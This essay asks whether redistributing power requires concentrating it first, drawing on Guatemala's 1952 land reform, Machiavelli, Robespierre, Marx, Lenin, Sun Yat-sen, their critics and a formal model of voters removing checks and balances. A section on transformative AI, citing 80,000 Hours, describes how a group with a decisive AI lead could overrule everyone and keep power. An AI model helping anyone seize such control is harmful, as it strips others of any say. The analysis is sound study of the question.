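# Whether redistributing power requires concentrating it first

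## What the question asks

People who hold power can often block reforms that would take it away from them. Some reformers who want to spread wealth or decision-making more widely therefore conclude that they must first gather enough power of their own to overcome this resistance, and share it out afterwards. Their critics reply that power gathered for this purpose tends to stay with whoever gathered it. This dispute recurs in the history of revolutions, land reforms and emergency governments. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have now taken it up, because a company or state far enough ahead in AI might be able to overrule everyone else.

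Guatemala in the early 1950s shows the problem. When Jacobo Árbenz became president in 1951, 2% of the population controlled 72% of the arable land. In June 1952 Congress passed his land reform, Decree 900, which took uncultivated land from large estates, paid the owners in government bonds and within two years gave land to about 100,000 families. The landowners fought it, as did the United Fruit Company, an American firm with large holdings in the country and close ties to officials in Washington. Árbenz had the votes in Congress but no firm hold on the army. In June 1954 a small force of exiles invaded with the backing of the US Central Intelligence Agency. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) recounts that the troops at Zacapa refused to fight because their officers feared an American invasion if the exiles failed. Árbenz then ordered the army to arm peasant and labour organisations, and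 lost what loyalty he still had among the officers. A State Department telegram of 27 June relays a colonel's report that the president "could not continue without army support". He resigned that evening. The exiles' leader, Carlos Castillo Armas, took over the presidency in July and reversed 95% of the redistribution.

Guatemala's landowners did not command the army and needed it only to stand aside, whereas landowners in neighbouring El Salvador had soldiers' support. Food First's *Agrarian Reform in El Salvador* describes a 1976 pilot reform that covered 4% of the land on terms very generous to the owners. Landlords defeated it with military and vigilante support, even though the military government had backed it.

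If Árbenz had replaced the army's officers and built a militia loyal to him before redistributing land, his reform might have survived. But no court, congress or regiment could have stopped him, and Guatemalans would have depended on his willingness to give up that power. There is some evidence both ways on whether he would have done so. He let the law take about 690 hectares of his own land, but when the Supreme Court blocked the reform in 1953, Congress voted, at his urging, to impeach four of the judges.

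### Power, assets and control

Power here means the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. Stead and Hobbs use nearly the same wording in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* and trace it to the sociologist Max Weber. By this definition, a person can hold an office without having much power. Árbenz was still president on the morning of 27 June, but he had lost most of his power when the troops at Zacapa stopped obeying.

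Power is concentrated when one actor or a small group can decide important matters without needing the consent of others. Árbenz never had this much power, since Congress amended his bill and the officers could bring him down. A transition is the period between the breakdown of one distribution of power and the settling of the next. A handover is the act by which a holder of concentrated power gives it up to others who can then refuse to give it back, so a ruler who opens a parliament but can still close it has not made a handover.

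Redistribution can move assets such as land, income or wealth to more people, regardless of who rules, or it can move control, giving more people the right and the ability to make decisions. Decree 900 did some of each. It gave land to families and gave more than 3,000 local committees a say over which estates would lose land. But the president decided final appeals, and the law gave more power to him and to a new national land department.

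Wealth can also spread while control over decisions narrows to fewer hands. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) presents a formal model in which voters choose this outcome. Checks and balances are rules that let separate bodies block or reverse one another's decisions. In the model they limit what a president can take for himself, and a president with little income from office is cheap for a rich elite to bribe. If the elite is organised enough to bribe him, the poor majority gains by removing the checks. The president then enriches himself, but he also redistributes income, because the elite can no longer afford to buy him off. Acemoglu and colleagues see this bargain in Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela, where 72% of those voting in a 1999 plebiscite approved a constitution that shifted legislative powers to President Hugo Chávez. A voter who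 wanted a larger share of income may have chosen sensibly, but one who wanted more people to take part in decisions got the reverse. Nothing in the model makes the president restore the checks later.

### The commitment problem

A plan to concentrate power now and share it later depends on a promise that others do not believe. When the time comes to share power, the leader will gain by breaking the promise, and nobody will be able to enforce it because the leader will already have defeated everyone who could. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. Even a leader who sincerely intends to share power may be unable to prove it beforehand.

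Opponents of reform face the same difficulty. A reformer might offer to let landowners keep the rest of their land if they give up their idle fields. But if the reformer will soon be too powerful to stop, the landowners have little reason to expect the offer to hold, so they have a reason to fight early.

*The Political Coase Theorem* is named after the proposition that, without transaction costs, people will agree on efficient policies however bargaining power is distributed among them. It reports a laboratory experiment that tested how far commitment problems undermine that result. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways of binding themselves, even where they had to redistribute political power before they could use them. The finding supports the view that a lack of guarantees, and not only greed or mistrust, hinders good bargains. Applying it to politics requires a large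 caveat, because an experimenter can enforce binding promises in a laboratory, but nobody can enforce the promises of a ruler who has defeated every rival.

One partial remedy is a limited mandate, in which others grant concentrated power for a stated task and time and can revoke it. This is meant to ensure that someone can enforce the limits throughout. Whether that enforcer survives in practice is an empirical question.

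### Why the question now concerns AI

The term transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) applies it to AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. It also gives a more detailed test, which AI could meet in several ways. AI systems could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. They could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of total wages in 2016. Or a technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself drive the change. This last route does not require a machine with the full range of human abilities, and it is the most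 relevant to who can coerce whom. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring machines that, without help, perform every economically valuable task better than humans.

Much of the economic debate about such a future concerns assets. Growiec and colleagues survey proposals that include a universal basic income, universal basic capital (a stake in productive capital for everyone) and taxes on computing hardware, robots and wealth. They expect the share of income that goes to physical capital, such as computers and robots, to rise towards 100% once AI can do all essential tasks. Only policies that change who owns that capital or who receives its returns would then reduce inequality for long. But they take tax rates as given and do not model who has the power to set or repeal them. A population could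 receive generous payments, and so gain assets, without gaining the control it would need to protect them.

*Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is concerned with control. Large undertakings have so far needed many willing people; the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak. If AI systems can do the work, a small group can act without persuading so many others. A group with a decisive lead in AI, meaning an advantage large enough to overrule every rival, would have the control that Árbenz lacked.

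80,000 Hours allows that people could concentrate power in their own hands reluctantly, because others were racing to build unsafe AI and doing so seemed the lesser evil. But it argues that once these people were secure, they would have no incentive to keep serving everyone else and could drop other people's interests whenever these became inconvenient. This is the same commitment problem, except that their power would rest on software rather than an army.

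### Three claims that sound alike

"Power must be concentrated before it can be redistributed" may mean that concentration is necessary for redistribution, that it makes redistribution more likely, or that it is enough to bring redistribution about. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The necessity claim is that control never spreads unless somebody has concentrated it first. One counterexample refutes it. A defender can narrow the claim to say that concentration is necessary wherever the opponents command armed force, and a counterexample must then come from such a place. Guatemala and El Salvador are consistent with the narrower claim but fall well short of proving it, since each shows only that one attempt failed. The claim also needs a strict definition of "concentration". Every reform takes some power, so if any winning coalition counts as a concentration, the claim is true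 by definition and gives reformers no guidance. Here, a coalition whose members can each walk out has not concentrated power, because it still needs their consent. Some writing on AI makes a different argument for concentration, which is that a sole developer would feel less pressure to skimp on safety and a single dominant country would face no great-power war. 80,000 Hours answers that some combination of regulation, international coordination and technical safety work could manage those dangers without a single controller. That exchange is about safety and doesn't settle whether control can spread without first being concentrated.

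The claim that concentrating power raises the chance of success is comparative, so a counterexample doesn't refute it. Seat belts save lives even though some people survive car crashes without them. Testing the claim means comparing how often attempts succeed with and without concentrated power, including the forgotten failures of both kinds. It also requires defining success, because concentration could easily raise the chance of beating the opposition while lowering the chance that the winner shares power afterwards.

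The sufficiency claim is that redistribution will follow once the right people hold enough power. A single ruler who promised to share power, won, and then kept that power is enough to refute the claim. Few people defend it, but many plans still assume it, describing in detail how power will be won and only briefly how it will be handed over.

### A simple model

Separating the chance of winning from the chance of sharing power makes the comparative claim easier to examine. Let *w* be the chance that a movement defeats its opponents, and *h* the chance that it hands over control if it wins. The chance that it redistributes control is then *w* × *h*. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the two chances combine.

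| Route | *w* | *h* | Control redistributed: *w* × *h* | Winner keeps control: *w* × (1 − *h*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Concentrated | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Limited mandate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On the dispersed route, a broad coalition acts without giving anyone the power to decide alone. It usually loses, but when it wins, many people already share control. The concentrated route wins far more often but rarely ends in a handover. The limited mandate has the highest product here only because the example uses middling values for both factors. Lowering its *h* from 0.5 to 0.3 would reduce the product to 0.15, below that of the dispersed route.

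With these values of *w*, the concentrated route beats the dispersed one only if 0.7 × *h* exceeds 0.18, which requires an *h* above about 0.26. More strength would not make up for an *h* of 0.1, since even certain victory would then yield only 0.10. But if the opponents are so strong that a dispersed movement's chance of winning drops below about 0.08, the concentrated route comes out ahead even with its low *h*. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is over how likely a dispersed movement is to win and how often winners give up power.

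Even if a leader sincerely intends to hand over power, *h* falls the longer the handover is delayed. Suppose the handover is planned for 20 years from now, and each year brings a 5% risk that control passes, through death, a coup or ordinary promotion, to someone without that aim. The chance that the aim survives is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. Even if its survival guaranteed a handover, the concentrated route would yield about 0.25. With a 27-year wait, the chance of survival falls to 25%, just under the break-even point.

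The model treats *w* and *h* as fixed, but preparations can change them. Árbenz, for example, lost his last backing in the army by trying to arm his supporters. The two may also be linked, since 80,000 Hours suggests that people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits. Advanced AI could change both. The model doesn't count assets, so a ruler who feeds and houses everyone but never leaves office counts as a complete failure. It also leaves out the deaths each route might cause.

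Its most serious omission is that one kind of failure may be permanent. Guatemala's reformers lost badly, and decades of civil war followed, but the peace accords of 1996 repudiated Castillo Armas's land policy. If a defeat leaves room for more attempts, three independent attempts with a 0.18 chance each give about a 45% chance that at least one succeeds. Lock-in, a distribution of power that the people living under it can no longer change, rules out further attempts. Stead and Hobbs include this in their definition of extreme concentration, which must create an order that people cannot meaningfully contest or reverse. If a winner who keeps control can also lock it in, the 0.63 in the concentrated row is the chance of never getting another attempt.

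Advocates of concentrating power first can use the same point, since a rival might lock in its own rule if the reformers lose. A failed dispersed attempt would then also be final, and the comparison would again be 0.18 against 0.07. The advocates may still prefer the concentrated route because they think a permanent well-meaning ruler is better than a permanent hostile one. The model can't be used to assess that argument, because it counts both rulers as the same failure.

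## The case for concentrating power first

The best-known defenders of concentrating power saw it as a temporary stage on the way to sharing control more widely, not as permanent rule, however well-meaning the ruler. They thought that reformers who skipped this stage would lose.

### Founders and wartime governments

In *Founding a Republic*, a chapter of his *Discourses* from the 1510s, Niccolò Machiavelli argues that, as a general rule, only one person acting alone can found a good republic or thoroughly reform an old one. On this basis he defends Romulus, the legendary founder of Rome, for killing his brother Remus and consenting to the death of his elected co-ruler, Titus Tatius. Machiavelli argues that a crowd cannot design institutions because its members disagree about which are best. But once people have lived under good institutions and understood their value, it is just as hard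 to get them to agree to abandon those institutions. He concludes that one person should found the state and many should maintain it.

Machiavelli's evidence is that Romulus set up a senate at once and kept for himself only command of the army in war and the right to convene the senators. When the Romans later drove out their kings, they had to do little more than replace the king with two consuls appointed each year.

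Machiavelli also compares two kings of Sparta who wanted to restore the city's ancient laws, a programme that, according to Plutarch, included cancelling debts and dividing up the land. Machiavelli says the ephors, magistrates who could check a king, promptly killed Agis as a would-be tyrant. Plutarch adds that Agis had replaced an earlier board of ephors but kept the office, and that a later board had him put to death. Cleomenes read Agis's writings and concluded that he could not serve the many against the will of the few unless he held sole authority. He had the ephors killed and restored the laws, but the Macedonians soon defeated him. The comparison is a good one because the two kings had much the same aims and opponents. However, it is evidence only about whether concentrating power helps a reformer win, since Cleomenes fell before anyone could learn whether he would give up his authority.

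Machiavelli's founder acts alone mainly because others cannot agree, whereas revolutionary France's leaders justified concentrating power by pointing to war. The National Convention, the country's elected assembly, adopted a constitution in June 1793 that gave the vote to nearly all adult men, and voters approved it that summer. But France was fighting most of its neighbours and rebels at home, and on 10 October the Convention put the constitution aside and declared the government revolutionary until the peace. The decree, which Alpha History's *The National Convention creates emergency government (1793)* reproduces, also sent garrisons into rebellious cities and made wealthy residents pay for them.

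In a speech to the Convention on 25 December, printed in *Speeches of Robespierre*, Maximilien Robespierre set out the theory of revolutionary government. He spoke for the Committee of Public Safety, the small group of deputies who directed the war and the government. He argued that a constitutional government protects a republic that already exists, while a revolutionary government has to establish one. In peacetime the law should protect individuals from the state, but during a revolution the state itself is under attack, and it cannot follow fixed rules because the dangers change constantly. He denied that this made the government arbitrary, and said that the more severe it had to be with its enemies, the more it should avoid needless interference in private interests. He saw no neutral option: "Either we shall rule, or the tyrants will rule us." He ended by asking for faster trials of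 foreigners and of generals accused of conspiracy.

On paper this was a limited mandate. The Convention had granted it for winning the war and could in principle take it back.

### Why Marxists expected the state to become superfluous

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels saw the opponent as a whole class, the owners of land and factories, and thought defeating it would take more than a military victory. In the *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his 1875 comments on a draft programme for the German workers' party, Marx wrote that between capitalism and communism lies a period of transition in which the state could only be a "revolutionary dictatorship of the proletariat", by which he meant rule by the working class.

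Marx did not have a single ruler in mind. In *The Civil War in France* (1871), he praised the Paris Commune, the elected council that governed the city for about two months that year. The Commune replaced the standing army with armed citizens, let voters recall their representatives, and paid officials a workman's wage. Engels was impatient with socialists who wanted to abolish authority all at once. He wrote in *On Authority* that a revolution is itself an act of authority, in which one part of the population imposes its will on the other with rifles and cannon. He thought the Commune should have used such authority more freely. But he also predicted, in *Anti-Dühring*, that the state would "wither away" once it had taken over the means of production on behalf of society.

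Vladimir Lenin assembled these remarks into one argument in *The State and Revolution*, which he wrote in August and September 1917 while hiding from Russia's Provisional Government.

He begins by defining a state as a special machine that one class uses to suppress another. Under capitalism a small minority suppresses the majority, which takes a large army, police force and bureaucracy. He thinks elections change this very little, because poverty and petty legal obstacles keep most workers out of politics. Even in Germany, which he considers the most favourable case, the Social Democrats had only one million members out of 15 million wage workers after nearly half a century of legal activity.

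Lenin holds that only the workers can break the owners' resistance, and only by taking power. They would still need a state, but the majority would now use it to hold down a minority. He expects this to be so much easier than the reverse that armed workers could manage it with almost no special apparatus.

Lenin thinks that running the economy no longer takes a separate body of officials, because capitalism has already reduced most administration to recording and checking. Anyone who can read and knows the four rules of arithmetic can do this work. He expects engineers and agronomists to go on working, under the workers' orders. As more people take part in administration, he argues, fewer can escape the common rules, and following them becomes a habit.

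Once society as a whole owns the land and factories, there are no classes left and so no class to suppress. The state's only remaining job is to enforce the rule that people receive goods according to the work they do. This rule has unequal effects because some people are stronger than others or have fewer children to feed. The state becomes unnecessary only in a later phase, when output is so high and work so satisfying that people contribute what they can and take what they need.

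Lenin insists that the workers must destroy the capitalist state by violence, but that their own state can end only by withering away. He expects coercive power to fall out of use rather than pass to anyone else.

### Sun Yat-sen's period of tutelage

Sun Yat-sen, a leader of the movement that ended China's monarchy in 1912, gave another reason for delay. He thought people needed to learn how to govern themselves. The new republic had adopted a provisional constitution and elected a parliament, but within a few years it had fallen to a would-be emperor and then to rival warlords. Sun blamed the revolutionaries for going straight to constitutional government.

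Sun Yat-sen's *Fundamentals of National Reconstruction* (1924) sets out three stages. In the first, a military government defeats the opponents of the revolution. In the second, "political tutelage", a government led by his Nationalist Party sends trained officials into each county. The officials help the inhabitants take a census, survey the land, organise a police force and build roads, and teach them to elect and recall officials and to propose laws and vote on them directly. A county that meets these standards governs itself. When all the counties in a province have done so, the province enters the third stage, constitutional government. When more than half the provinces have reached this stage, a national assembly adopts a constitution.

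Sun planned to spread control from the bottom up, one county at a time, and set out what each county had to achieve. His plan was more specific than anything Robespierre or Lenin offered.

### The shared argument

These writers disagreed about who should hold power and what it was for, but most of their reasoning fits a common pattern:

1. People who benefit from the existing distribution of power will resist losing it, by violence if necessary.
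2. They are organised and have money, officials and often soldiers, while the people who would gain from a change are mostly unorganised.
3. A half-measure warns and angers them but leaves them able to strike back.
4. Reformers must therefore overpower them before sharing anything.

Agis's death and Árbenz's fall in Guatemala fit all of this, but the claim about half-measures is weaker than it looks. Landowners have far more reason to fight a regime they expect to crush them than one they expect to take a fifth of their land. The claim works best for reformers who can strike before their opponents expect it, as Cleomenes did with the ephors. It gives much less support to a party that has said for decades that it intends to seize power.

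Machiavelli and Sun add reasons for concentrating power that would apply even if nobody resisted. Defeating the old elite will not be enough if people cannot agree on a constitution or have no practice in governing themselves. But these are reasons to have someone draft a constitution or train citizens, and neither job obviously requires the power to overrule everyone.

### A formal version

Acemoglu and colleagues formally model a version of this argument in which the elite uses money instead of force. In their model, voters may remove checks and balances to make a president too expensive to bribe.

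The players are a poor majority, a rich minority that makes up a share δ of the population, a president and a legislator. Average income is ȳ, and the rich receive a share θ of all income. The government taxes everyone at the same rate, up to a ceiling τ̄. It can spend the revenue on transfers to the poor, transfers to the rich, or "rents", which are what politicians take for themselves. A politician from the poor majority cares about his own gain and about his group. His utility is

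*V* = α*v*(*R* + *b*) + (1 − α)*U*ᵖ

where *R* is his rents, *b* is any bribe, *U*ᵖ is the income of a poor citizen and α is the weight he puts on private gain. The function *v* rises with his takings, but each extra unit adds less than the one before.

Voters first hold a referendum on whether the constitution will have checks and balances (γ = 1) or not (γ = 0), and then elect the president and the legislator. Everyone then learns whether the rich have organised, which happens with probability *q*. If they have, they offer bribes in return for particular policies. The politicians then set policy. The president decides everything unless there are checks, in which case he proposes taxes, transfers and rents, but the legislator can change who gets the rents. Finally, the policies take effect and the rich pay the bribes they promised.

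With checks, the legislator would divert any rents to himself, so the president sets none aside and gives all the revenue to the poor. This is what the poor want, but it leaves a president who has gained nothing from office, and even a small bribe is worth a lot to him. A president without checks takes rents up to a level *R*∗, at which one more unit for himself is worth as much to him as one more unit for the poor:

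α*v*′(*R*∗) = (1 − α)/(1 − δ)

He already has the policy he likes best. To move him away from it, the rich would have to pay him at least as much as they would gain.

An invented country illustrates this, with ȳ = 90, δ = 0.2, θ = 0.6, τ̄ = 0.4, α = 15/16 and *v*(*x*) = 2√*x* − *x*/6. Before tax, each poor person earns 45 and each rich person 270. Taxing at the ceiling raises 36 per person and leaves each poor person with 27. The formula gives *R*∗ = 16.

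| Constitution | Are the rich organised? | President's private gain | Income of each poor person | Income of each rich person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks (γ = 0) | Makes no difference | 16 | 52 | 162 |
| Checks (γ = 1) | No | 0 | 72 | 162 |
| Checks (γ = 1) | Yes | 3.1 | 27 | 327 |

Without checks, the president keeps 16 of the 36 in revenue and shares the other 20 among the poor, who are four-fifths of the population, so each receives 25. With checks and no bribe, the poor share all 36 and receive 45 each. With checks and an organised elite, a bribe of about 3.1 persuades the president to send all the revenue to the rich.

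The bribe is this small because the rich only have to match the president's utility under checks, which is 4.5. Without checks, his utility is 8.25. The rich cannot then bribe him to give the poor nothing, because even keeping the entire revenue of 36 would give him a utility of only about 7.3.

The poor can expect an income of 72 − 45*q* with checks and 52 without them. They do better without checks if *q* is above 20/45, or about 0.44. This is an instance of the paper's general condition,

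*q* > *R*∗/(τ̄ȳ)

which applies when α is above a threshold α∗, meaning that politicians care a good deal about private gain. Below the threshold the condition becomes *q* > *v*′(*R*∗)*R*∗/*v*(*R*∗). If the rich can never organise, voters always keep the checks, and if the rich always can, voters always remove them.

One result is that an elite can lose income by being better organised. When *q* rises from 0.4 to 0.5, voters remove the checks and a rich person's expected income falls from about 228 to 162.

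The paper also adds a court to the model. If honest judges detect and stop bribery with probability *s*, then (1 − *s*)*q* replaces *q*. Suppose *q* is 0.6 in the invented country, so that voters would remove the checks. Judges who stopped half of all bribery would lower this to 0.3, and voters would keep the checks. The case for an unchecked president therefore applies to countries with weak courts, and strengthening the courts is an alternative. But the model takes *s* as given, and reformers may still doubt that they can get honest judges while the elite influences appointments.

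### Evidence from Ecuador, Venezuela and Bolivia

Acemoglu and colleagues support the model with three countries where voters had repeatedly elected presidents who promised change and then dropped it. Ecuador's Abdalá Bucaram won in 1996 on a redistributive platform but imposed spending cuts, and street protests drove him from office within a year. Two more presidents lost office, in 2000 and 2005. Rafael Correa, elected in 2006, told supporters, "We won the elections, but not power." He said power still belonged to the banks, the established parties and the media connected to the banks. In April 2007, 82% of voters backed his call for a constitutional convention. His party won 80 of the convention's 130 seats, and the convention's first act was to dissolve the sitting congress. The new constitution, which 64% of voters approved in 2008, allowed the president to dissolve the legislature once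 in each term and to call referendums on almost any subject.

Venezuela's two main parties agreed in 1958 to share power and take turns in office. Carlos Andrés Pérez later won the presidency, then carried out free-market reforms that he had not campaigned on. After Hugo Chávez's new constitution of 1999, the legislature let him rule by decree for a year from 2000, for 18 months from 2007, and for another 18 months from 2010. A 2004 law enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32. Five judges resigned in protest, so Chávez could nominate 17.

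In January 2009, 61% of Bolivian voters approved a constitution that strengthened President Evo Morales. It ended the supermajority requirement for confirming some senior appointments, including those to the national electoral court. The share of Bolivians who told pollsters they were satisfied with democracy rose from 24% in 2005 to 50% in 2009, which suggests that voters did not think they were losing their say.

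These histories fit the model, but they don't establish that bribery, or the fear of it, drove the votes. Much of the evidence on motive comes from the presidents' speeches, and a president who wants more power has reason to blame an oligarchy. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that none of the speeches contains the idea that checks make a president cheaper to bribe. Bucaram's spending cuts also have a simpler possible explanation, since a president who is short of money may break his promises without being bribed.

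A working-paper version of the study by Acemoglu and colleagues examines voters' views directly, using a 2008 survey of 18 Latin American countries. A quarter of respondents thought a president could have sufficient grounds to shut down congress. In the countries that had removed congressional checks on the president, people who wanted the government to reduce inequality were more inclined to think so, and this link was about 12 percentage points stronger than elsewhere. This matches the model's prediction, but by 2008 some of these respondents already had a redistributive president in conflict with congress and may simply have been taking his side.

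### Why the holder would stop

Overpowering the old elite spreads control only if the winner then gives some of it up. Machiavelli, who is the most open about this danger, warns the founder not to leave his authority to an heir, because people are more inclined to evil than to good and a successor might misuse it. But he relies only on the founder's own wisdom and virtue to prevent this. Rome is weak evidence that this is enough, since Romulus kept command of the army, kings ruled for about two centuries after him by the traditional dates, and the Romans had to expel the last one.

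Robespierre also saw the risk, saying that the republic would die on the day its revolutionary government fell into treacherous hands, and that the government's good faith needed closer scrutiny as its power grew. But he described enemies who plotted openly when spared and secretly when threatened, often disguised as patriots. If enemies behaved this way, a lack of visible plots was no evidence that the danger had passed. He added that some of them sat in the Convention, so any deputy who proposed ending the emergency could himself come under suspicion. The speech therefore undermined the Convention, the only body that could have enforced the mandate.

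Lenin's answer depends on his definition of a class. Classes differ in their relation to the means of production, so once everyone owns these in common there is by definition no ruling class, whatever powers officials may have. This ignores the possibility that officials who control the factories and the police will want to keep them. Marx's anarchist rival Mikhail Bakunin had already objected that workers who became rulers would stop being workers. The best Marxist reply is the Commune's system of recallable officials on ordinary wages, backed by an armed population. But Lenin also describes the workers' dictatorship as the organisation of their "vanguard", the most politically advanced part of the class. A vanguard may be better at seizing power than a whole people, but the state is supposed to wither because everyone is armed and takes part in running it. Lenin doesn't explain how rule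 by a vanguard becomes a state run by everyone. He also leaves the timing open, saying there is no material for answering the question.

Sun set the clearest tests for ending party rule, but he let the party that would lose power decide when the people had passed them. His movement's 1906 programme had limited military rule to three years in each district and the provisional stage that followed to six, but the 1924 plan dropped these limits. His party eventually allowed competitive elections in Taiwan, more than 60 years after his death.

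In the model, the president redistributes income because he is assumed to care about the poor. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if he cared only about private gain (α = 1), the poor would never want to remove the checks. The game also ends after one round of policy, so he never has to decide whether to leave office. All three real presidents faced that decision, and they changed the rules so they could stay longer. Chávez was still president when he died in 2013. Morales's party wanted to let him run for re-election indefinitely but settled for a two-term limit because it lacked a two-thirds majority in the constitutional assembly.

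## The case that concentrated power is not given back

In 1873, more than 40 years before Marxists first governed a large country, Mikhail Bakunin predicted that revolutionaries who gathered power to free the people would keep it. Several Marxists who shared Lenin's aims later said much the same about his party.

### Bakunin's prediction and Marx's replies

In *Statism and Anarchy*, Bakunin asked whom the workers would rule once they became the ruling class. He expected them to rule the peasants or, if German workers won, the Slavs. He also argued that the 40 million Germans could not all sit in the government, so a few people would govern in everyone's name. Even former workers would, once in office, stop being workers, look down on those who still were, and represent only themselves. He thought elections would make this worse by giving minority rule the appearance of popular consent.

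Bakunin predicted that the party's leaders would set up a state bank controlling commerce, industry, farming and even science, and would divide the people into an industrial and an agricultural army under state engineers. The Marxists said this dictatorship would be temporary, but he answered that no dictatorship has any aim except to perpetuate itself.

Marx copied long extracts from Bakunin's *Statism and Anarchy* into a notebook in 1874 and 1875 and wrote replies between them. The two men were already enemies, and the International, a federation of workers' organisations, had expelled Bakunin in 1872. The notes first appeared in print in 1926 as *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy*.

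Marx says the workers would rule over the capitalists and other old classes for as long as those classes existed, but not over the peasants. He says a workers' government would have to improve the peasants' lives at once to win them over, and should let them move to collective ownership voluntarily. This is sensible policy for a government that needs the peasants' support, but it does not bind a government strong enough to do without it.

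Marx gives two conflicting answers on whether 40 million people could govern. "Certainly!" he writes, since the system would begin with self-government in each commune. But he also asks whether a whole trade union sits on its own executive committee, which implies that a few people would govern. The trade union answer is better, because delegating a task does not automatically make the delegate a master, although Bakunin writes as if it did.

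Marx's reply on elections is weaker. He argues that the character of an election depends on the voters' economic situation, and that once classes disappear, distributing public jobs becomes a business matter that lets nobody dominate others. This assumes that power over people comes only from property, which is the point Bakunin disputed. For example, an official who assigns housing can dominate the applicants without owning the buildings.

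Marx answers the charge that workers in office cease to be workers by saying that a factory owner does not cease to be a capitalist when he becomes a town councillor. The comparison fails because the councillor still has his factory, while a worker who becomes a minister has left the workshop. Marx's better example is the manager of a workers' cooperative, who gives orders without ruling anyone. However, the cooperative's members can dismiss the manager, take him to court or find work elsewhere. If the state owned every workplace and ran the courts, workers could only dismiss their managers, and only while elections stayed free.

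Bakunin took the phrase "scientific socialism" as proof that a learned minority would rule. Marx replies that the phrase was only meant as a contrast with utopian schemes, which explains the wording but not who would hold office. He says the dictatorship would end when the workers had destroyed the economic basis of class but, like Lenin after him, does not say who would decide that this had happened.

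Marx's last complaint is that Bakunin's position amounts to doing nothing until some day of general liquidation. This is unfair, because Bakunin called for total rebellion, but he never explains how a loose federation of associations would defeat an army. In the terms of the simple model, Bakunin was mainly arguing that the chance of a handover, *h*, is close to zero, while Marx was arguing that Bakunin's own route had almost no chance of winning, *w*, and both could be right.

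### Three Marxist critics

In *Our Political Tasks* (1904), Leon Trotsky attacked Lenin over the organisation of the Russian Social Democratic party, which had split the year before. Trotsky complained that the party's committees no longer led strikes or demonstrations and did little except print and distribute leaflets. By contrast, he wrote, the organisers of an 1896 strike by cigarette makers in Odessa had built up a fund, worked out when the factories' stocks would be low enough for a short strike to succeed, and arranged shared meals at which committed strikers sat among the undecided.

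The party's committees deduced from Marxist theory what the workers needed and spoke to liberal politicians on their behalf. Trotsky called this substitution and thought the party would come to run itself the same way. The party organisation would replace the party, the central committee the organisation, and finally a dictator the central committee. At each step, a smaller group claims to know what the larger one wants and so sees no need to ask.

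Lenin had described the revolutionary Social Democrat as a Jacobin (a member of Robespierre's faction) tied to the workers' organisation. Trotsky replied that the Jacobins had combined absolute faith in an idea with total distrust of actual people. He argued that a leader who is certain of his plan will blame every setback on intrigue and try to remove the intriguers. As a remedy, he proposed a broad party controlled by its members. In a passage quoted by the later Trotskyist writer Tony Cliff, he added that a new regime's tasks would be too complex to solve without long disputes and competition between different methods.

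The passage on substitution is famous because it seems to foretell Stalin. Geras, in *Classical Marxism and Proletarian Representation*, notes that for about 75 years most readers knew the pamphlet only second-hand, and knew that passage best. People tend to remember predictions that come true, so this one is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The passage also concerned a small, illegal party that had to hide from the police.

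Karl Kautsky, German Social Democracy's best-known theorist, wrote *The Dictatorship of the Proletariat* (1918) when Lenin's party, the Bolsheviks, already governed Russia and had dissolved its elected Constituent Assembly. He argued that a class can rule, in the sense that its interests prevail, but is too shapeless to govern, which only an organisation can do. In practice, a dictatorship of the working class is therefore a dictatorship by a party. If workers support several parties, some workers will end up under the dictatorship of others.

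Kautsky argued that Marx had used "dictatorship" for the position of a class with an overwhelming majority, not for a form of government. The Paris Commune had begun with free elections, in which voters chose 65 revolutionaries of every socialist tendency and 21 opponents.

Kautsky went on to argue that a socialist government with majority support would need force only against people who attacked democracy. Only a minority government has reason to suspend democracy, he argued, and it must then depend on the army and a centralised organisation. Letting people organise freely would undermine its power, but stopping them would prevent the self-organisation that socialism requires. Opponents who cannot vote will take up arms unless they become apathetic. A party that loses an election can try again, but the loser of a civil war can expect destruction, so each side fights to the end. This suggests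 why even rulers who would like to step down may not dare to, since the more people they have harmed, the more they have to fear from their successors.

Kautsky said less about how to win. He conceded that dictatorships are better at waging war, and that ruling classes might use violence against an elected socialist majority. He answered that in a democratic state even the army depends on public opinion, and that people will fight for rights they value. He had Western Europe in mind, and allowed that force could hold workers down in an agrarian country with few of them. Guatemala was such a country in 1954, when Árbenz lost power despite his majority in Congress.

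Rosa Luxemburg's *The Russian Revolution*, which she wrote in a German prison in 1918, criticises both Kautsky and Lenin for treating democracy and dictatorship as alternatives. Luxemburg, a leader of the German revolutionary left, wanted workers to seize power and use force against property owners. But she thought socialist democracy had to begin the moment they took power, and could not arrive later as a Christmas present for people who had loyally supported a handful of dictators.

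Luxemburg's best-known sentence, "Freedom is always and exclusively freedom for the one who thinks differently", introduces a practical argument. She says a party can tear down the old order by decree, but no party programme contains the thousands of measures needed to build a new one. People find these measures by trying things and criticising failures in public. Without elections, a free press and freedom of assembly, she argues, mistakes go uncorrected and officials become corrupt. Eventually a few dozen leaders run everything and occasionally invite selected workers to applaud their speeches and approve their resolutions unanimously.

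Unlike Bakunin, she did not consider this inevitable. She blamed much of what the Bolsheviks had done on the world war, the German occupation and the failure of German workers to revolt. She thought the danger lay in turning emergency measures into a theory for other countries to follow. Van Duin (2018) also reads her as predicting bureaucratic dictatorship only if developments abroad did not halt the decline. No lasting socialist revolution followed in Western Europe, so Russia's history cannot show whether one would have halted the decline.

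### Replies from Lenin and Trotsky

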